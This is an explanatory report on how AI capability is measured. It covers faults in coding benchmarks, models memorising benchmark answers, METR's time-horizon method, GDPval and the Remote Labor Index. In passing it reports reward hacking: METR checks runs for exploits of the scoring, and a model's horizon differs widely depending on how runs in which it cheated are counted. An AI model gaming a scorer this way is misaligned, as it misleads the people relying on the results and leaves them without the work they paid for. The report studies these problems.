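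Testers fix the scoring rule in advance, so they can't lower the standard after seeing a favourite model's work. A human judge who likes a model's writing might overlook a wrong figure, but a program that checks the figure will mark it wrong. However, a mistake in the rule affects every run of every model, and may go unnoticed for years.

### Tests that reject correct work

In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific details of the solution, like the function name in the pyreverse task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the instructions never mentioned. One task described a single error in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a fix for three errors, so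 an AI that corrected only the described error failed.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the suite. That is still well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier. If nobody could pass those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, only about 3 points above the best model's 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the suite and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

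*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,865 longer tasks from 41 software projects. According to Scale Labs, which publishes the suite, people added missing requirements to vague bug reports instead of discarding those tasks. The best score on the suite's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI audited those too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and teams of five engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the full set was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

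If 30% of the suite's tasks are broken, even a model that passed every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%, so "broken" is unlikely to mean impossible. Some of the broken tasks are probably too easy. For 9.4% of the public tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little and accepted incomplete work. The February audit was unlikely to find such tasks, because it examined only those that a model had trouble passing. On the other broken tasks, a model might guess or remember the hidden requirement.

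OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks after either audit. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail and a second score for any cleaner subset of tasks. That improvement would take little work, since anyone with the verdicts could recalculate existing results.

A better fix is to check the tests before using them. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had working engineers write 100 new programming tasks. He confirmed that each task's reference solution earned full marks and that unchanged code earned none. Nearly half the tasks also came with alternative, lazy and deliberately deceptive solutions, which the scoring program had to classify correctly. An alternative solution with a different function name would have exposed the fault in the pyreverse task. These checks catch only the errors that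 someone thinks to write a solution for, and more than half the tasks lacked the extra solutions. The two best scores on the 100 tasks were 67.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63.7% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Training on the answers

Another weakness of public tasks is that some models were trained on the tasks and their solutions. AI companies train models on text and code from the internet, which includes the bug reports and fixes that make up SWE-bench.

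OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its auditors had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called `edit_only`, which the instructions didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced this setting around version 4.1.

OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points that added to their scores, because a model that has memorised a fix might have been able to work it out anyway.

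The obvious fix is to keep tasks secret. Mercor wrote a private extension of Terminal-Bench, a public suite of command-line work, and reports that Opus 5.5 scored 83.5% on the public tasks but 47.5% on the extension. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because the new tasks may be harder. Specific Labs instead licensed private code from companies. Its *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that the leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%, but there were only ten tasks, so replacing one or two could change that figure a lot.

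Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faults like those in SWE-bench. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI advertised a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal programming suite without disclosing what was in it. Pigott compromised by publishing 24 of his 100 tasks, so readers can judge the kind of work involved, though they have to trust him about the other 76.

### Too much context and too little equipment

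Stating every requirement is one way to make a test fair, but it removes the work of finding out what is required, which is often a large part of the job. The instructions in APEX-Agents are complete. One task asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places and specifies which valuation model and which dated accounts to use. A real manager might only ask whether the shares look expensive. Brand and Burnham note that the suite's files, unlike its instructions, are deliberately messy, with duplicates and material from unrelated projects, though they can't say how realistic the mess is.

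Fixing SWE-bench's hidden requirements by adding them to the instructions therefore makes this problem worse, because it leaves the AI less to discover. Testers can avoid the trade-off by putting the missing information somewhere else the AI could find it. Mercor did this in its September revision of APEX-Agents, where some details appear only in messages between colleagues. Mercor (2026) found that models sometimes searched for a missing figure in one run but didn't in the next. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, passing all four attempts on 56.3% of tasks.

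Scores can also be too low because the model had poor tools. Brand and Denain measured 33% for one DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Brand and Burnham suspect that the 79 tools in APEX-Agents handicap models, because many models would do better writing ordinary code than learning the tools' commands.

Limits on spending and steps also affect scores. Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, acknowledged that its first runs held the models back by stopping at $2 or 50 steps per task. Part of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% may therefore be due to higher limits.

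Giving every model the same scaffold makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't guarantee that any model performs at its best. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, first reproduced a result published by OpenAI so that it could be more confident that its setup wasn't causing low scores. Limits also need updating as models learn to make use of more time. In July 2026, Scale Labs raised the step limit for newer models from 250 to 500 on *SWE Atlas*, a suite that tests understanding of large programs. The higher limit is fairer to the newer models but makes their scores harder to compare with those of older models.

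### Choosing tasks that are easy to check

The hardest problem to fix is that testers choose tasks they know how to score, and these tasks are not a representative sample of the job.

SWE-bench includes a fix only if the programmer also wrote tests for it, which favours small, isolated bugs. OpenAI's reviewers then removed over two-thirds of the tasks they examined, many because the description was unclear. Of the remaining tasks, 87% were bug fixes, although programmers also design new features and reorganise old code. Xu and colleagues say they kept to fairly straightforward tasks because a program had to score them, and left out work such as proposing new products or designing a system. They warn against concluding from their results that any particular job is at risk of full automation.

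Checklists and AI judges allow a wider choice of tasks, but someone must still be able to write down in advance what a good answer contains. In APEX-Agents, 422 of the 480 tasks require only a written message, and the answer to many of the banking tasks is a single number.

Choosing tasks that are hard for AI creates a bias in the other direction. Vidgen and colleagues let their experts try out tasks on current models while writing them, and Pigott selected his final 100 for difficulty. Such suites leave out much of the routine work that AI already does well, so a score of 60% could understate how many everyday requests a model can handle. A tester can't calculate how far the two biases offset each other, and a suite's percentage is not an estimate of the share of a job that AI can do.

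Before writing the tasks in APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 analysts, consultants and lawyers how they spend their time. The respondents spent 47% of it on core professional work, and the researchers based the suite on that work. The rest went on administration, communication, learning, unproductive time and meetings, which no task in the suite requires an AI to attend.

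## Measuring ability by the length of task completed

A score on a task suite depends on how hard its tasks are, so 60% on one suite may reflect more ability than 80% on another. Once models pass nearly everything, testers have to write a new suite, whose scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, addresses this by measuring tasks from several suites on a single scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person.

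A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by the time a person would need to complete it. People often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone. An AI system usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its results.

### From stopwatch to curve

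*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30.

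METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and times them. Typically about four people try each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks in the current suite and used an expert's estimate instead.

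Next, METR chooses a scaffold for the model using a separate set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each real task. A program scores the runs, and reviewers check suspicious ones for reward hacking, which means getting a pass by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the task's human time, *t*:

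log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂ *t*

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when *p* is 50% and about 1.39 when *p* is 80%. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Setting the left side to zero gives a 50% horizon of 2 to the power α/β. METR finds the 80% horizon the same way, using 1.39 in place of zero.

### What one curve implies

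On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, over which the log-odds fall by 1.39, so β is about 0.41. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, which lowers the log-odds to about −0.30 and the chance of success to 43%. The same calculation gives a length for any success rate:

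| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 43% | 8 hours |
| 1% | About 12,500 hours |

The top and bottom rows are not believable. Nobody tested Opus 4.5 on a task that takes a person six years, and the bottom row is there only because the curve never reaches zero. The 99% figure has the same problem. Measuring it properly would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to write and hard to time people on. And if 2% of the tasks rejected correct answers, even a perfect model would appear to have no 99% horizon. For these reasons, METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon.

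Many employers still need the missing number. If a system succeeds at 80% of 27-minute tasks and its mistakes are independent, it has only about a 2% chance of getting through a day of 18 such tasks without a mistake. Yet the curve gives the same system a 43% chance of completing a single eight-hour task. These figures would conflict only if a long task were a string of independent short ones, and METR tries to choose tasks that aren't. During a long debugging task, the system can notice that a fix didn't work and try another, but when it handles separate tax queries, each answer goes to a client, and it may have no chance to correct a mistake.

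A 50% success rate could mean that the model has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest. METR's data fall between the two. GPT-5's horizon on the original suite was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the 50% rate suggests, but a firm that learns which tasks the model always passes can rely on it for those.

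### The series and its ceiling

In January 2026, METR published a revised suite of 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table combines those results with later ones.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
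| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too long to measure reliably |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), and those for Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newer models are probably somewhat high.

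Nobody doubts that the horizons have grown enormously, but estimates of how fast depend on the starting date and the suite:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using old figures for models before 2023) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Replacing tasks made the measured trend faster, even though the models were the same. The revised suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and warns that its trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes.

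Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours, a doubling time of 196 days leads to a horizon of about 19 hours a year later, while 89 days leads to about 92 hours. Some forecasters predict when an automated coder will arrive by estimating when models will reach the horizon it would need. Their dates will therefore differ greatly depending on which doubling time they use, even if they work from the same chart.

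Results from the suite can't show which extrapolation is right. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and the longest take about 30 hours. To find where a model's success falls to 50%, testers need many tasks that it fails, and the best models of 2026 fail few. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. According to Lee, METR's David Rein stressed that the group meant it when it called this measurement extremely noisy. METR had also measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

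With so few long tasks, the way a handful of runs is scored can change the result greatly. METR reported three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures gives the lowest figure, counting them as successes when the scoring program passed them gives the highest, and leaving them out gives one in between. Each choice is defensible, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, but an employer would not have received the work it paid for. The highest figure is also about nine times the length of the longest task, so it comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

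METR's newest results, published in November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence on public models' ability to do AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and showed that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

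### Critics of the human times

The horizon is measured in hours of human work, so errors in timing the humans become errors in the horizon. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed an exceedingly small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes its contractors as professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This background answers any doubt about their skill, but it hardly makes them typical programmers. Each task also had only about four attempts, so one unusually slow person can change its measured length considerably.

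Using only successful attempts to time tasks creates another bias. If two people finish a task in three and five hours and two others give up after ten, METR would count it as a 3.9-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the timings as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

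If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too, so the doubling time doesn't change. It would change if the factor varied with task length. For example, METR may have assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data and asked METR to provide it.

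The largest known gap in the timings is between people who know the work and people who don't. Kwa and colleagues compared how long contractors and regular maintainers took to make a small set of real changes to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. METR accepts that its timings probably overstate how long such work takes an expert in a normal job, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. If the 5-to-18-fold difference applied to Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, an established employee would need only 18 to 64 minutes.

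If the exponential trend continues, such a correction only delays when AI systems reach a given task length. Making up a factor of 5 to 18 takes between 2.3 and 4.2 doublings, which is 15 to 27 months at the slow doubling time and 7 to 12 months at the fast one.

Other critics object to the choice of tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, an online post from December 2025, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time. Passing one or two more would have lengthened a model's horizon significantly. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning work, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do.

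METR partly addressed the complaint about the number of long tasks when it revised its suite. The revision more than doubled the tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, and lowered the upper bound of Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. METR also keeps most of its tasks private, but a company can still train a model on thousands of similar problems. The model would really get better at such problems, but its time horizon could then rise much faster than its ability at other work.

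### Does longer mean harder?

These disputes rest on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care that went into METR's tasks but called the graph's premise flawed, partly because it measures difficulty in human time. Copying this report out by hand, for example, may take a person days, but it is not nearly as hard as that length suggests. Researchers can test whether the assumption is good enough to be useful.

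Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks in METR's own suite. They allowed difficulty to rise with the time humans need in any pattern, instead of assuming a straight line. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, except between about two and 30 minutes, where length made almost no difference. A model whose horizon rises from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This mainly affects models of GPT-4's era. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score that doesn't convert difficulty into hours, and after rescaling, it matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may be a good record of growing ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

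The tasks are also unusually tidy. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a situation that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on both.

METR found that time horizons in other domains grew exponentially at a similar pace to those in software, but from very different starting points. Horizons for visual computer use, in which a model operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A model with a five-hour horizon on software would manage only about three to eight minutes of this work. A model doing an accountant's job may well have to operate programs this way.

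Even a short time horizon can be measured if success falls as tasks get longer. But success does not fall with the time a person would need in the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects whose results human evaluators judge. Nguyen and Fithian cite similar findings. METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A likely reason is that a model fails because it lacks a particular ability. If it can't tell whether a drawing looks right, it will fail at a one-hour drawing just as it will at a 20-hour one.

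When task length hardly affects success, the formula still produces a horizon, but one that is close to meaningless, because the formula divides by a β near zero. Suppose a model succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. Its curve crosses 50% at about four minutes. If a slightly better model scores 52% and 47%, its curve crosses at about three hours, so an improvement of seven percentage points makes the horizon about 45 times as long.

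### Horizons from real work

AI companies can also estimate horizons from the work people give their models. In January 2026, Anthropic published estimates from Claude's usage records that put 50% success at task lengths of about 3.5 hours for requests sent by other companies' software and about 19 hours for conversations in its chat application. These estimates are difficult to compare with METR's because a person in a conversation can correct mistakes and divide the work into steps, and because people mostly bring tasks they expect Claude to manage. This selection is probably strongest for the longest tasks.

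OpenAI's records of its own research are closer to a test. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, its programming agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. They completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. If each group of tasks is placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve through the newer figures crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours, and one through the March figures crosses it at about 50 minutes. Each curve is based on only two points, too few to check its shape, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Results also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved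 writing code for the systems that run the models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. He is right that a manager at OpenAI who expected a 16-hour horizon would be disappointed, but the measurements may be consistent. If OpenAI's hours are how long its own experienced staff would take, and an outside contractor would need 5 to 18 times as long, then 2.2 hours becomes 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale, a range that includes the figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A fixed difference between contractors and employees can't explain that, though four months is a short time to judge a trend.

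One proposal is to record other attributes of each task alongside human time, such as how messy it is, how much background knowledge it assumes and what it costs. The time horizon doesn't account for the cost of running the AI, so a model that completes an eight-hour task gets the same credit whether the attempt costs $5 or $5,000. Nguyen and Fithian's method could help select the attributes, since it can test how well each one predicts difficulty. They suggest that human time may not be the best predictor for robots.

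How much judgement a task requires is also worth recording. METR's November update included some tasks chosen because they require it. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's own researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful.

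## Experts comparing AI work with a professional's

When nobody can specify in advance what good work looks like, testers can ask people qualified to recognise it. They give an AI system a client's brief and files, then ask these judges whether its finished work is at least as good as what a professional made from the same brief. This lets testers use tasks that a program can't mark, such as designing a floor plan or editing a video.

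GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are the two best-known tests of this kind. In February 2026, the best AI system matched or beat the professional 74% of the time on GDPval but only 4% of the time on the Remote Labor Index.

### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) named *GDPval* after gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. They picked 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, favouring those with the highest total pay among jobs done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own work. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and the professional's finished product.

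In one task, the AI plays an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer preparing a quote for a possible client. It receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and delivers the quote as a spreadsheet. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, but half take four hours or less.

The grader, another professional from the same occupation, reads the request and files, then ranks the AI's version and the human's without being told which is which. A comparison takes over an hour, so the published results cover only the 220 tasks OpenAI has made public. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues say graders could sometimes guess which work was the AI's, for instance because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

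When GDPval launched, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, has tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on GDPval tasks. But in its version an AI judge compares models with each other, so its scores can't be used to extend OpenAI's series.

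Both appearance and substance affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained black squares where a character had failed to display. A prompt telling it to check its formatting removed the squares and, along with other improvements, raised its win rate by five percentage points. A client who cared only about correct figures might have ranked the two models differently from the graders.

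### What winning more than half the time means

Ties count in the AI's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professional would score more than 50%. If 14% of comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, it would score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro did much better than that, since graders preferred its work more than twice as often as the professional's. This impressive result doesn't show that the model could hold any of the 44 jobs.

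A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. In about 23% of the ratings, they judged the AI's work to be better. Just under half the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic". The "catastrophic" ratings, about 3% of the total, were for work that would do harm, for example by insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis.

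GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly one in 55 of its products was catastrophic. At that rate, an employee who finished one such task a day would produce catastrophic work about every 11 weeks. Newer models may do this less often, but we can't tell from their win rates.

A firm that wants to catch such mistakes has to pay someone to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the total time when an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

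time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the model's win rate and *H* is the time the professional needs to do the task. On the public tasks, *H* averages 404 minutes and *R* averages 109. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and wins 39% of the time, so the total is about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as the professional working alone. With a win rate of 74%, the work would get done about 1.8 times as fast. Even a model that never lost would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast, because the reviewer would still need 109 minutes.

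These figures probably understate the savings. The review times come from graders seeing a task for the first time, and a manager who knew the work would be quicker. The formula also leaves out the time spent reviewing a human's work. But it shows why a model that finishes a task 90 times as fast as a professional may save very little for a firm that carefully checks the model's output.

The average also combines very different results across sectors. At launch, the strongest models came close to parity with professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model did badly in some other sectors.

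### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from finished projects instead of asking professionals to write tasks. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. They paid an average of $41 for each past project and kept 240 projects in all. Each includes a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. On average, the original work took 28.9 hours and cost $633, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200.

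One project is to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voiceover. Another is to turn a scanned plan, photographs and measurements into a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

Three evaluators independently compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the majority decides. They ask whether the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. If the professional's work has minor flaws, they excuse similar flaws in the AI's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

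Evaluators have to open the files, not just look at the pictures. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image that was supposed to show its 3D model. But the image came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. When the developers tried replacing the evaluators with an AI judge, it greatly overrated the newest AI models.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Because almost all the AI work was failing, they would have agreed about 94% of the time even if each had passed 3% of it at random.

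The researchers' own checks are more informative. They reviewed every piece of AI work that passed, then reviewed comparisons from 50 random projects and found none in which the evaluators had wrongly rejected the AI's work. But a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate as high as 5.8%. At that rate, the best system's correct score at launch could have been about 8% instead of 2.5%.

### From 2.5% to 16%

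The best score has risen more than sixfold since the launch. The numbers of projects in the table follow from the published percentages.

| AI system | Results published | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
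| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early reports, including one in the newsletter Import AI (2026), gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had scored only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% corresponds to 35 passes out of 218, and 15.8% to 38 out of 240, so the evaluators apparently scored the other 22 projects later and passed three of them.

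Fable 5 still led the leaderboard on 23 July 2026, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Companies have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, so the best achievable rate is probably higher today.

With only 240 projects, luck has a large effect on the scores. If we treat the projects as a random sample of similar work, the standard error of Fable 5's score is √(0.158 × 0.842 / 240), or about 2.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 20%. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is five projects and could easily be chance. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is 18 projects, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much only about 1% of the time.

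Some of the rise since October 2025 comes from better testing conditions. At launch, AI systems generally had an hour per project and spent $2.34 on average, never more than $30. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. Testers also added a second AI agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent kept revising until the critic approved the work or the money ran out.

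The Center for AI Safety gives no score for the same model under both the old and the new conditions, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gain came from the new conditions. But Brand and Burnham learned from the developers that Claude Opus 4.5 already had more software and a much longer time limit than the systems tested at launch, and it scored only 3.75%. More time and software alone therefore probably didn't help much.

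The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is the best evidence that the models themselves improved. Both used the same scaffold and critic. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, but Fable 5 also cost more to run, so its budget paid for less than three times as much work. The model probably explains most of the difference between their scores. The rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is harder to interpret, since a better model, the critic and chance could all have contributed.

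This matters to anyone extrapolating the trend, because testers who have raised a time limit from one hour to 24 won't get the same gain by doing it again, while models may keep improving for years. The budget also matters to anyone considering replacing a freelancer. If Fable 5 used its full $150 on every attempt, each accepted project would cost about $950 in attempts, more than the average freelancer charged. Most attempts finish below the limit, so the real figure is lower, but the client would also have to pay someone to find the 16% worth accepting.

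Outsiders can't check most of this, because the developers keep 230 of the projects private so that companies can't train on them. In November 2026, Epoch AI rated the test "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

### Why the two tests disagreed

The gap between 74% and 4% is not due to different models. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although it ran on a lower reasoning setting in the second test. The tests differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

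| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their own work | Mostly projects that freelancers had already completed |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, drawings, video and audio |
| Tools at launch | Web search and a way to run code, for OpenAI's models | A command line with image, speech and video generators, or a Linux desktop |
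| Judges | Professionals in the same occupation, for over an hour | Trained evaluators, for about 11 minutes |
| Standard | As good as the professional's work, or better | As good as the professional's work, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The difference in project length probably isn't the main reason the scores differ, because success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer. Cutting its average project to seven hours might not raise the score much.

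The type of output probably matters most. Most of the AI work that passed at launch involved sound, images, writing or data, while many of the failures came from projects that required the AI to inspect something visual and correct it. One system produced an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Others drew a house that changed between views. An AI system can reread a report it has written, but many systems couldn't tell whether the 3D models they made looked right.

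Poor tools made this worse. Programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so models had to use less capable alternatives. When a system used the video generator it was given, the generator's faults, such as garbled text, appeared in its work. Fable 5 had much better tools and still failed on most projects, so tools can't explain the whole gap.

The choice of tasks also lowered the Remote Labor Index scores. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. A company whose work was split evenly between tasks like GDPval's and tasks like the Remote Labor Index's would have seen a combined rate of about 39% in February 2026, though neither test produced a figure close to that.

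GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ less in their standards than in their scores. Both require the AI to match a professional, and GDPval counts work that falls short as a loss even if a client could have used it. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index know which version is the AI's and are warned in training about common AI faults, which may make them stricter. But strictness can't explain why about 18% of the AI work at launch had corrupt, empty or unusable files and 36% was incomplete.

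An accountant mostly produces spreadsheets, forms and letters, so GDPval is the better guide to that part of the job, but it would be badly misleading for an architect or an animator.

### Asking workers whether a manager would accept the work

Testers can also ask judges whether the AI's work is good enough without showing them a professional's version. This is much cheaper, so *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) could cover far more of the economy than GDPval or the Remote Labor Index.

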